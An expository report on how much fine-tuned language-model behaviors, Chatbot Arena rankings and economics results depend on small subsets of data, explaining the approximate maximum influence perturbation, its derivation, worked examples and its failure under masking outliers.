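# Sensitivity of alignment behaviors to removing a small part of the fine-tuning data

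## The question and the terms it uses

Sensitivity to data removal is the degree to which a trained model's behavior depends on a small part of its training data. Suppose a developer trains a language model further on 10,000 example conversations and finds that it then refuses 90% of the harmful requests in a test. The question is whether it would still refuse about 90% if it had been trained without 100 of those examples, or even 10, chosen to lower the refusal rate as much as possible. If the rate holds, many overlapping examples support the behavior. If it collapses, the behavior depended on 1% or 0.1% of the data, which should concern anyone who cites the 90% as evidence of safety.

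The method for asking this comes from econometrics. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) showed how to approximate the small subset of a study's data whose removal would most change its result. They found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could overturn the results of several economics papers. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

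A regression produces a coefficient, and refitting it usually takes seconds. With a language model, the result is a pattern in what the model writes, and getting a new result requires another training run.

### Fine-tuning

In pretraining, an optimization procedure adjusts a large language model's weights (the learned numbers inside the network) to make it better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous text collection. The resulting model can continue a document, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or decline to answer them. Fine-tuning develops these behaviors by training the model further on far fewer examples. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, puts the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation and the supervised fine-tuning that followed at 4.9. Because fine-tuning takes so much less computation,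 researchers can test the removal question by fine-tuning the pretrained model again without the 100 examples, whereas repeating pretraining for every candidate set would be impractical.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. For each example, training raises the probability of the answer by minimizing the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. If some of the answers refuse dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse those requests and may also learn to refuse similar ones that it never saw.

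Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference. DPO scores each response y as β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and β controls the strength of the update. Training widens the margin by which the preferred response's score exceeds the rejected response's score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, points out that such a pair can improve a model even when supervised training on the preferred response alone would not help, or would hurt. Deleting a pair removes a comparison, and the preferred response by itself may give little hint of what the model learned from that comparison.

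Real datasets are larger than the 10,000 in the opening example. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used data from the Olmo project and, after cleaning, had 1,944,341 SFT examples and 258,622 preference pairs for training. One percent is about 19,400 examples or 2,600 pairs, so "a small fraction" can still be more text than a person would want to read.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model or only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only an add-on, called an adapter. It freezes an original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

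Adapters make it practical to train a model dozens of times, but a removal result from an adapter may not hold for a fully fine-tuned model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, 120 of them with LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training on three ordinary instruction datasets, and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same three. The two recipes also differed in learning rate, so the adapter may not explain the whole gap.

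The random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, introduces chance into fine-tuning. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects a fine-tuned model through the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters, and comparisons across several seeds are rare because they take so much compute. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset with three seeds, the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A fall from 90% to 85% after deleting 100 examples is therefore no larger than the change a new seed can cause with the same data. The test also adds noise. If the true rate is 90%, a test of 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

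### Refusal, sycophancy and honesty as rates

Testing whether a behavior persists when part of the fine-tuning data is removed requires a numerical measure of the behavior. The usual measure is a behavior rate, the share of a fixed set of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior. Each such rate covers only part of what people mean by the behavior's name.

To measure refusal, Cao and colleagues gave every model 288 harmful requests, limited each answer to 128 tokens, and had another language model label the answers as refusal, compliance, gibberish, or deflection. In a deflection, the model lectures the user or offers something harmless instead of what the user asked for. Their main figure is harmful compliance, the share of answers labeled compliance. Because some answers are deflections or gibberish, this figure is not 100% minus the refusal rate, so comparing studies that report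 one with studies that report the other requires care.

Neither figure covers harmless requests, so a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned a selected set of training answers into refusals. After this change, a model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusal of harmless prompts, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

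A drop in refusal rate can also have two internal explanations. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues fitted probes, which are directions in a model's internal activations that track a concept, on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that complied with most of the harmful requests. So when refusal drops in a removal experiment, the model's behavior has changed, but it may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally.

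Sycophancy has no agreed measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question the framing of a request for advice. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer to side with the user, can be scored most cleanly. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) start from 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answers correctly. They object to the answer in one of 11 wordings, which range from blunt ("That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake") to milder. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of answers the model changes to a wrong one, averaged over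 the wordings.

The flip rate does not measure flattery or responses to questions without a right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tries to cover such questions by having people or other models rate a model's responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes further benchmarks, one for how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure and one for excessive validation of the user's self-image. Because the flip rate uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, a model that never accepts any correction, even a justified one, gets a perfect score of zero.

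Different tests of agreement may measure different behaviors. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong opinion stated by the user acts through one set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while an empty challenge such as "Are you sure?" acts through a distinct set. If the two behaviors depend on different heads, the training examples that matter most for each may differ too.

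Honesty is broader still, and no single rate measures all of it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them, which means asserting what one can justify, qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what one does not know. This differs from accuracy, since a model that presents lucky guesses as facts is often right but still dishonest in this sense.

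One measurable part is abstention on questions that have no available answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions. Some leave out necessary information, such as a request for a dog's drug dose that gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask something nobody knows. A response counts as abstaining if it doesn't answer directly, whether it says only "I don't know" or explains what is missing. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Like the refusal rate, it is inadequate on its own, because a model that abstains from everything gets a perfect score. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Their automatic judge was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample, which is another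 reason to be cautious about interpreting small changes.

Not lying is a separate part of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first pressure a model to say something false, then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it "believes", meaning what it says consistently when it has no reason to say otherwise. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, they record a lie. A model can therefore pass while holding a false belief. It could also get a perfect score by evading every question, because the test doesn't count evasive answers or lies of omission as lies. Luo and colleagues mainly study abstention in their experiments on training data, and results about abstention don't directly show whether a model lies.

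### Removing, adding and rewriting examples

After measuring a rate, one can change the fine-tuning data in several ways, and people discussing "how much a few examples matter" tend not to distinguish between them.

Random removal deletes a given fraction of the examples without regard to content. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 examples in the opening case contain a refusal. Removing 100 examples at random will delete 0.6 of those refusals on average, leaving about 59. Stability under random removal is therefore a weak result, and we should expect it whenever a dataset has any redundancy.

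Worst-case removal deletes the most influential set, meaning the examples whose absence changes the rate the most. In the example, this set might include all 60 refusals, or it might consist of something less obvious. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 examples out of 10,000, so researchers estimate which set is worst and then retrain without it. They use random removal as a control. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, scored 25,000 training examples for their likely contribution to a behavior, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. They compared the results with those of models retrained after deleting the same number of random examples. This comparison is needed to separate the effect of losing those particular examples from the effect of losing that much data.

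The effect of adding examples is a separate question from the effect of removing them, and it can be very large. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on a single math word problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but omitted the initial rate. Over ten updates, they trained the model to respond more like a frozen copy of itself that was instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions. The model's success rate on unanswerable test questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%.

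The payphone problem came from a pool of 679 unanswerable ones. When Li and Gu trained on six others from the pool, one at a time, four of them also brought the abstention rate above 80%. In a dataset with that many substitutes, deleting any one of them should make little difference. Training on a single example can therefore create a behavior that would persist if that example were removed from the full dataset. The recipe also sampled 320 responses to the one problem, which is more emphasis than any example gets in an ordinary pass through a large dataset.

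Rewriting keeps a training prompt and replaces its answer. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the SFT data with answers that either encouraged or discouraged abstention, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same examples. Rewriting had a much stronger effect. A rewrite removes the original answer and also adds a new one, which may teach the opposite behavior. A large effect from rewriting is therefore poor evidence that the behavior depended on the original answers.

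In this report, removing examples means leaving them out of the fine-tuning data from the start, so finding the effect requires training a model without them. Luo and colleagues start every run from the same base model and keep the configuration and the order of the data fixed, so that a reshuffle cannot account for the differences. Deleting 100 examples from a developer's storage does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on them. Other techniques do act on a finished model. Chen and colleagues removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by disabling a small number of attention heads, with little loss of accuracy and without needing to know which training examples had produced the behavior.

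## The econometric measure and how it is computed

A standard error estimates how much a study's result would vary if researchers kept drawing new random samples from the same population. Real data depart from this ideal. In a household survey, interviewers fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers are lost or garbled in processing, and there is rarely a good reason to think these gaps are random. The people a policy eventually reaches also differ from those in the study, if only because time has passed. Broderick and colleagues point out that researchers tend to believe such departures are small and should have little effect on the conclusions. Their measure checks whether a small gap in the data could have a large effect by estimating the most a result could change if a given share of the data were missing.

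### Weights, sets and proportions

The calculation starts with a number φ, such as a regression coefficient, on which the study's conclusion depends. Each of the N data points gets a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the point stays in the analysis and 0 if it is removed. Refitting with a list of weights w gives φ(w), which equals the original value φ̂ when every weight is 1.

The maximum influence perturbation, Ψ_α, is the largest value of φ(w) − φ̂ that can be reached by setting at most αN of the weights to zero, where α is a small fraction such as 1%. The most influential set consists of the points whose weights are set to zero to produce this largest change. An analyst often knows what size of change, Δ, would overturn the conclusion and wants to know how little data could produce it. The perturbation-inducing proportion is the smallest α at which Ψ_α exceeds Δ.

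The measure considers only increases in φ, so the analyst defines φ so that an increase undermines the conclusion. Suppose an estimated effect θ̂ is positive and statistically significant (its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero). To test whether the effect could change sign, the analyst sets φ = −θ and Δ = θ̂. To test whether it could lose significance, φ is minus the lower end of the confidence interval, −(θ − 1.96σ/√N), where σ/√N is the standard error. To test whether it could become significant in the opposite direction, φ is minus the upper end, −(θ + 1.96σ/√N). Of these three changes, losing significance requires removing the least data, and becoming significant in the opposite direction requires removing the most.

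Computing the measure exactly is impractical even for small studies. There are about 1.05 billion ways to drop 4 of 400 data points, and each requires a refit. At one second per refit, that would take more than 33 years.

### The approximation

The approximate maximum influence perturbation, or AMIP, replaces the billion refits with one fit, some calculus and a sort. The trick is to let the weights take fractional values. A point with a weight of 0.9 counts nine tenths as much as the others, and φ(w) becomes a smooth function that one can approximate by a straight line around the original data:

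φ(w) ≈ φ̂ + Σ (wₙ − 1) ψₙ, where ψₙ = ∂φ/∂wₙ at w = 1.

The slope ψₙ is the influence score of point n. Dropping the point takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the line predicts a change of −ψₙ in φ. For a set of points, the predicted changes add up. The αN points with the largest predicted increase in φ are therefore those with the most negative scores, so sorting the scores finds them. The AMIP is minus the sum of those scores. If fewer than αN scores are negative, the sum includes only the negative ones, since dropping any other point would not raise the predicted φ.

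It remains to compute ψₙ without refitting the model once per point. Broderick and colleagues assume that the fitted parameters θ̂(w) solve an equation of the form

Σ wₙ G(θ, dₙ) = 0,

where dₙ is the n-th data point and G is usually the gradient of the loss on that point. This covers least squares, maximum likelihood and a number of other common methods. One can picture each data point pulling on the parameters, with the fit at the place where the pulls balance. If the weight of one point changes slightly, the pulls no longer balance, and the parameters have to move until they do. The implicit function theorem gives the rate of this movement. Differentiating the equation with respect to wₙ at the original weights yields

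H · ∂θ̂/∂wₙ + G(θ̂, dₙ) = 0, with H = Σ ∂G/∂θ taken over all the data,

and therefore

∂θ̂/∂wₙ = −H⁻¹ G(θ̂, dₙ).

Multiplying by the gradient of φ with respect to the parameters gives the influence score:

ψₙ = −(∂φ/∂θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ G(θ̂, dₙ).

If φ also depends directly on the weights, as it does when it contains a standard error, the score gains the term ∂φ/∂wₙ. When G is a gradient, H is the curvature of the total loss. The formula only works if H has an inverse. H is easy to invert in a regression with ten coefficients, where it is a ten-by-ten matrix, but in a language model it would have billions of rows, so influence scores there need further approximations.

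Two simple cases show which data points have the most influence. For an average, G(θ, d) = d − θ and H = −N, so ψₙ = (dₙ − mean)/N, and the most influential points are those farthest from the mean. For a regression on a single predictor x centered at zero, ψₙ = xₙeₙ / Σx², where eₙ is the residual, the gap between the actual and fitted outcomes. A point needs both an unusual x and a poor fit to have much influence, and a point with an extreme x that lies exactly on the regression line has no first-order influence.

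The average also shows how the linear approximation errs. Dropping m points changes an average by exactly −Σ(dₙ − mean)/(N − m), with the sum over the dropped points, but the approximation divides by N instead. It therefore understates the change by a factor of 1 − α, which is hardly noticeable at 1% and serious at 50%. More generally, Broderick and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions and for small α, the approximation's error is at most proportional to α, while their bound on the change itself is proportional to √α. At α = 0.01, √α is ten times as large as α, so the error should be a small part of the total. However, they don't expect the constants in these bounds to be useful in practice, so the theorem is of little help in judging the error on a particular dataset. In a simulated regression with 5,000 points, the approximation was very good as long as they removed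 less than about 2.5% of the data.

### Refitting once

The last step is to delete the chosen set and run the original analysis again. Suppose the quantity of interest changes by c. The maximum influence perturbation, Ψ_α, is the largest change over all sets of at most the allowed size, and the chosen set is one of them, so Ψ_α ≥ c. This lower bound holds exactly, however crude the approximation used to choose the set.

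The refit can therefore prove that a result is fragile, but not that it is robust. If the estimate changes sign, anyone can delete the same data points and confirm the change. If it doesn't, deleting some other set of the same size might still change the sign, and ruling that out would take the billion refits. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Broderick says of the theory behind the approximation that "the user doesn't need to trust that", because the user can drop the points and check.

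A similar caution applies when the approximation cannot reach Δ even by dropping every point with a negative score. Broderick and colleagues report the proportion as "NA" in this case. This should be read as meaning that the approximation found no small set whose removal would change the estimate by Δ. Removing a large set might still do so, since the approximation is not reliable for large sets.

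### Signal, noise and shape

Whether a result is fragile depends on three numbers. The signal is Δ, the change that would overturn the conclusion. The noise, σ_ψ, measures the typical size of the influence scores:

σ_ψ² = (1/N) Σ (Nψₙ)².

The noise also estimates the standard deviation of √N·φ̂, so dividing it by √N gives the usual standard error. The shape, T_α, is what remains of the AMIP after dividing by the noise:

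T_α = −(1/N) Σ Nψₙ/σ_ψ, with the sum over the αN most negative scores.

Since the AMIP equals σ_ψ·T_α, the approximation predicts that dropping a fraction α can overturn the result exactly when

Δ / σ_ψ ≤ T_α.

The shape lies between 0 and √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.0995 at α = 1%. At that α, normally distributed scores give a shape of 0.0266, and scores from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, give 0.0022. Outliers make a result more fragile by inflating the noise, but they reduce the shape because the calculation divides by the noise, which makes the rest of the tail look thin. Broderick and colleagues found that the shape varies relatively little among common distributions, so for a given α, the ratio of signal to noise mostly determines whether a result is fragile or robust.

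Suppose N measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.05, and a researcher concludes that the true average is positive. The signal is 0.05 and the noise is 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05. At α = 1% the shape is only 0.0266, so the conclusion holds. The shape reaches 0.05 at about α = 2.1%, where the AMIP predicts a change of sign. The exact figure is about 2.0%, slightly lower because of the understatement described above. The largest 2% of the measurements average roughly 2.5, so they contribute about 0.05 to the mean, which is all of it.

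This calculation does not depend on the sample size. Changing the estimate's sign requires dropping about 20 of 1,000 measurements or about 2,030 of 100,000, which is roughly 2% in both cases. The t-statistic, the conventional measure of certainty, does depend on the sample size. It is the estimate divided by its standard error, which here equals 0.05 × √N. With 1,000 measurements it is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and with 100,000 it is about 16, far above it. More data from the same source therefore makes the estimate more precise, but dropping about 2% of the points can still change its sign.

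A t-statistic above 1.96 means that the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1.96/√N. This threshold falls toward zero as the sample grows, while the shape, which is the threshold for reversal, settles at a constant. With normally distributed scores and α = 1%, the two thresholds coincide at around 5,400 observations. In larger samples, some statistically significant results can still be reversed by dropping 1% of the data. With 100,000 observations, these are the results with t-statistics between 1.96 and about 8.4. Findings of no significant effect are even less robust. For any fixed α, dropping that fraction of a large enough sample can make an insignificant estimate significant, because the estimate has to move by only a tiny amount.

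The example also has no outliers, errors or mistaken assumptions. The measurements come from a normal distribution, and the conclusion that their average is positive is true. A fragile result therefore isn't evidence of bad data or a bad model, because it can arise simply from an effect that is small compared with the variation among individual points.

### Results in economics

The Mexican microcredit study covered about 16,500 households and compared business profits between communities where a lender had expanded access to small loans and communities where it had not. The estimated effect was a loss of 4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of size 4.95, so the approximation predicted that removing it would change the effect to a gain of 0.40. Broderick and colleagues reran the regression without that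 household and got a gain of 0.398. When they removed 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, the estimate became a statistically significant gain of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

The change of sign is less serious than it sounds, because an estimate of −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88 was never good evidence of a loss, and the original study did not treat it as significant. Removing the 15 households is more of a concern because it would change a reader's conclusion from "microcredit had no clear effect on profits" to "microcredit raised profits". Broderick and colleagues analyzed six other microcredit trials in the same way. In all seven, dropping less than 1% of the data could change either the sign or the significance of the effect on profit.

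The Oregon Medicaid experiment is a harder test because its original results were strong. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and researchers later surveyed winners and losers about their health. All seven health measures improved, most with p-values well below 0.01. Gaining coverage through the lottery raised the share of people who reported that their health was not poor by an estimated 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. This estimate became slightly negative when Broderick and colleagues dropped 155 respondents (0.66% of the sample), and negative and statistically significant when they dropped 219 (0.94%).

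For most of the other measures, dropping around 0.5% of the respondents also changed the sign of the effect. The most robust measure was the share of people who rated their health as good or better, where changing the sign required dropping 1.18%. The most sensitive was the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities. Dropping 10 people out of roughly 22,000 made that effect statistically insignificant.

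Some results held up much better, so the measure doesn't flag every study as fragile. Progresa, a Mexican program, gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. In the last period of the study, consumption among the eligible poor had risen by 33.9 units, with a standard error of 4.5. Broderick and colleagues had to drop 4.1% of the sample to make this effect insignificant, 6.6% to change its sign, and 9.4% to make it significant in the opposite direction.

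The same program also appeared to raise consumption among households in those villages that were not poor enough to receive the cash, but dropping just three households made this effect statistically insignificant. The original researchers had already removed every household with consumption above 10,000, a standard precaution against outliers. All of the removed households were in the non-poor group, so the result for that group was fragile even after trimming, while the result for poor households was robust without it. Researchers who trim extreme values therefore still need to check how much a result depends on the values that remain.

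In nearly every case, refitting produced the change that the approximation predicted. The approximation failed most clearly in a more elaborate model that combined the seven microcredit trials. There, removing points chosen to lower a variance that was already near zero raised it instead.

The method has since spread beyond economics. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, used it on a study comparing gene activity in cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Dropping less than 1% of the cells could flip the results for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell could do so for hundreds. Combining genes into groups did not remove this sensitivity. Biologists usually summarize such comparisons by listing the groups of related genes that stand out most, and dropping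 less than 1% to 2% of the cells could replace at least half of the top ten groups.

That list is a ranking, which doesn't change smoothly with the weights of the data. It stays the same under small changes in the weights and then jumps, so it has no useful derivative. Shiffman and colleagues avoided this problem with a heuristic built from the influence scores of individual genes. A behavior rate has a similar problem, since each response either counts as a refusal or doesn't.

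### Votes about language models

Rankings of language models have the same problem in a simpler form. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how many votes one would have to drop to change which model ranks first.

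Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking players from the outcomes of their matches. Each language model i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a score difference of 2 gives the stronger model an 88% chance. The site fits the scores by maximum likelihood, treating a tie as half a win and half a loss. This is a logistic regression in which each vote is a row with +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for every other model, so the formula above gives the influence scores.

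Because a ranking changes in jumps, Huang and colleagues broke it into pairs. The set of the top k models changes only if some model inside it falls below some model outside it. With M models in all, there are at most k(M − k) such pairs to check, and for each pair the difference in scores, θᵢ − θⱼ, changes smoothly. The procedure starts with the pair whose scores are closest. It computes the influence of every vote on the difference, including votes that involve only one of the two models, drops the most influential votes and refits all the scores. If the order of the pair has reversed, it stops. Otherwise, it goes on to the next pair. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor.

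Dropping two votes (0.003%) from a historical set of 57,477 swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The table lists the smallest removal that Huang and colleagues found to change the leader in each of their datasets, including two from sports.

| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
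| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes in the first row were both upsets. One user wanted to know how to write Python classes that others could install, another wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a résumé, and each preferred a far weaker model's answer to the one from one of the two GPT-4 versions. In a logistic regression, a vote has a large residual when the fitted scores made the opposite outcome nearly certain, so it makes sense that upsets like these would be the most influential votes. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1,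 it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. Broderick suggested to MIT News that the users may have misclicked or not been paying attention. But the content of the answers doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry scores, so another upset between the same two models would have had the same influence.

The 0.003% figure is so small partly because the top two models were almost tied. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, and the leader on Chatbot Arena changed in 23 of 100 trials. In all the other datasets, the leader never changed. They also removed the runner-up and all its matches from the Chatbot Arena data, after which changing the leader took 38 votes, or 0.07%. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63 votes, or about 0.1%. These wider gaps made the ranking more robust, but it was still fragile.

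Allowing for statistical uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. The site also publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place if the data don't clearly show which is better. Dropping 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models were in first place.

MT-bench was much more robust. It consists of 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and careful questions probably explain this. The table gives some reason to doubt that the judges are the main cause, since MT-bench was also far more robust than the public arenas when a language model did the judging. The questions are a more plausible explanation, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a near tie at the top less likely. Changing the questions while keeping the same models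 would help separate these explanations.

Each share in the table is an upper limit on the smallest share of votes whose removal changes the ranking. Huang and colleagues refitted the scores after each removal, so the changes are real, but the method may have missed a smaller set. Several votes can have a large effect together even though none of them has a high influence score alone. A small set that changes the ranking may therefore exist even when the search finds none.

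These votes resemble the data that developers use for fine-tuning. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. DPO applies the same formula to the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model's behavior might lead to more thoughtful ways of collecting them. The leaderboard is a much easier case than a fine-tuned model because it has one score per model, and refitting it to check the answer takes only moments.

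### Whether a worst-case subset is a fair test

An obvious objection is that the worst case reflects the thoroughness of the search more than any weakness in the study. If someone searches every small subset of a dataset after seeing the outcomes, it is hardly surprising that they find one that overturns the result. No ordinary accident would remove exactly those points. In the example with 100,000 measurements, dropping 2% at random would typically move the average by about 0.0005, a hundredth of what it would take to change the sign.

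Broderick and colleagues concede much of this. They don't claim that a fragile analysis is invalid by the standards of classical statistics, or recommend discarding it. They propose reporting the measure next to the standard error and treating a fragile result as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations. They argue that research aims to learn about a population, not a sample. If small changes to the sample can reverse the conclusion, and the population is always changing, then we should be less confident that the finding is general.

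They also question whether the average is always what matters. In a farming trial, the total yield matters, regardless of whether a single plant produces most of it. But if a loan program raises average profit by making one household rich while the rest end up destitute, most people would consider it a failure. A policymaker who learns that such a result depends on one household has learned something the standard error does not show.

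This defense seems right, but how widely it applies depends on how the data were collected. If the households with the most extreme profits are the most likely to refuse an interview, the missing data may well resemble the most influential set, and the worst case is a realistic concern. If the data are close to a random sample of the population of interest, the worst case is a remote concern. The measure gives the size of the possible damage but not its probability. It also considers only the loss of existing points, so a result that survives losing 10% of the data could still fail among people unlike anyone in the study.

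The list of influential points is often more useful than the percentage. If those points are mistakes, as the two votes on Chatbot Arena may have been, the analyst can argue for correcting them and reporting the new result. If they are genuine, the conclusion depends on a few unusual cases, and readers should know which ones. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a newer method that scales to millions of observations, so large datasets are becoming easier to inspect this way, at least for conventional statistical models.

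Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) argue in *Testing Most Influential Sets* that a change of sign is an arbitrary cutoff, which can cast doubt on stable effects and miss cases where a few points have excessive influence. Every dataset has a most influential set, so they ask how much influence that set would have by chance alone. For linear regression, they derive the answer from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, under which a few points can have a very large effect by chance. If the tails are light, or if the set grows more slowly than the sample, the largest influence follows a Gumbel distribution, under which extreme values are much rarer.

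To apply the test, an analyst sets aside the most influential set and divides the remaining data into blocks. The analyst then finds the largest influence in each block and fits the appropriate distribution to these maxima. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of an influence at least as large as that of the most influential set. A low p-value means that the set has more influence than ordinary sampling variation can explain.

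The two approaches can disagree about the same data. In the example with 100,000 normal measurements, the most influential 2% is the upper end of a normal distribution, so a test for excessive influence should usually find nothing wrong, even though dropping those points changes the sign. Konrad and Kuschnig's test is better for someone who suspects contamination or a few freak observations. But finding no freak observations gives little assurance that a conclusion would hold in a slightly different dataset.

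## Why adding up single-example influences can miss the worst set

The AMIP estimates the effect of dropping a set of examples by adding up their influence scores. Each score describes the effect of slightly reducing one example's weight while the others stay the same. But removing an example changes the fitted model, which can change how much the next removal matters. A set can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of its scores, and choosing examples only by their scores may miss it.

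### Two outliers that mask each other

Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin, y = βx, to 102 data points. Fifty points lie at (1, −1) and fifty at (−1, 1), which alone would give a slope of −1. The other two, at (100, 98) and (100, 102), raise the slope to 0.990. The analyst wants to know whether dropping two points, about 2% of the data, could make the slope negative.

| Points dropped | AMIP prediction | Slope after refitting |
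|---|---|---|
| (100, 98) | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| (100, 102) | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Both | 0.980 | −1.000 |

Removing either distant point alone changes the slope little, because the other keeps the line close to where it was. Dropping (100, 98) raises the slope slightly, since that point lies just below the line, and dropping any of the 100 ordinary points also raises it. The AMIP therefore drops only (100, 102), no matter how many removals the analyst allows. Refitting without that point gives a slope of 0.960, and the analyst concludes that the allowed removals can't change its sign.

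The exact formula for this kind of regression, which *Finding Most Influential Sets* derives, makes the error visible. Dropping a set S lowers the slope by

Σ xₛrₛ (over the dropped points) / Σ xᵢ² (over the remaining points),

where rₛ is a dropped point's residual in the original fit. The AMIP has the same numerator, but its denominator includes all the points. For the two outliers the numerator is 199. The AMIP divides it by 20,100, when the correct denominator is 100, because the outliers supplied nearly all the variation in x. Its estimate is too small by a factor of 201.

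The problem remains even if the effect of each single removal is computed exactly. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, proved that as a pair like this moves farther out, the sum of the two exact single-removal effects tends to zero. The effect of dropping both tends to the difference between the pair's slope and the slope of the remaining data, which is 2 in this example.

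### When ranking fails and refitting helps

Masking doesn't require a contrived dataset. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added a clump of ten, also with a downward trend, up and to the right. The clump made the overall slope 0.52, and dropping it restored a slope of −0.99. With a limit of ten removals, the AMIP selected a mix of clump points and ordinary ones, and the slope stayed positive after refitting. The same thing happened when the 1,000 ordinary points had almost no variation in x, so the clump alone determined the slope.

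The AMIP can also miss a single outlier if it is extreme enough. In another simulation, one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) changed the slope from −1 to nearly 1. The fitted line passed so close to this point that the point's influence score was almost zero, and the AMIP dropped an ordinary point instead. Computing the exact effect of removing each point on its own did identify the outlier.

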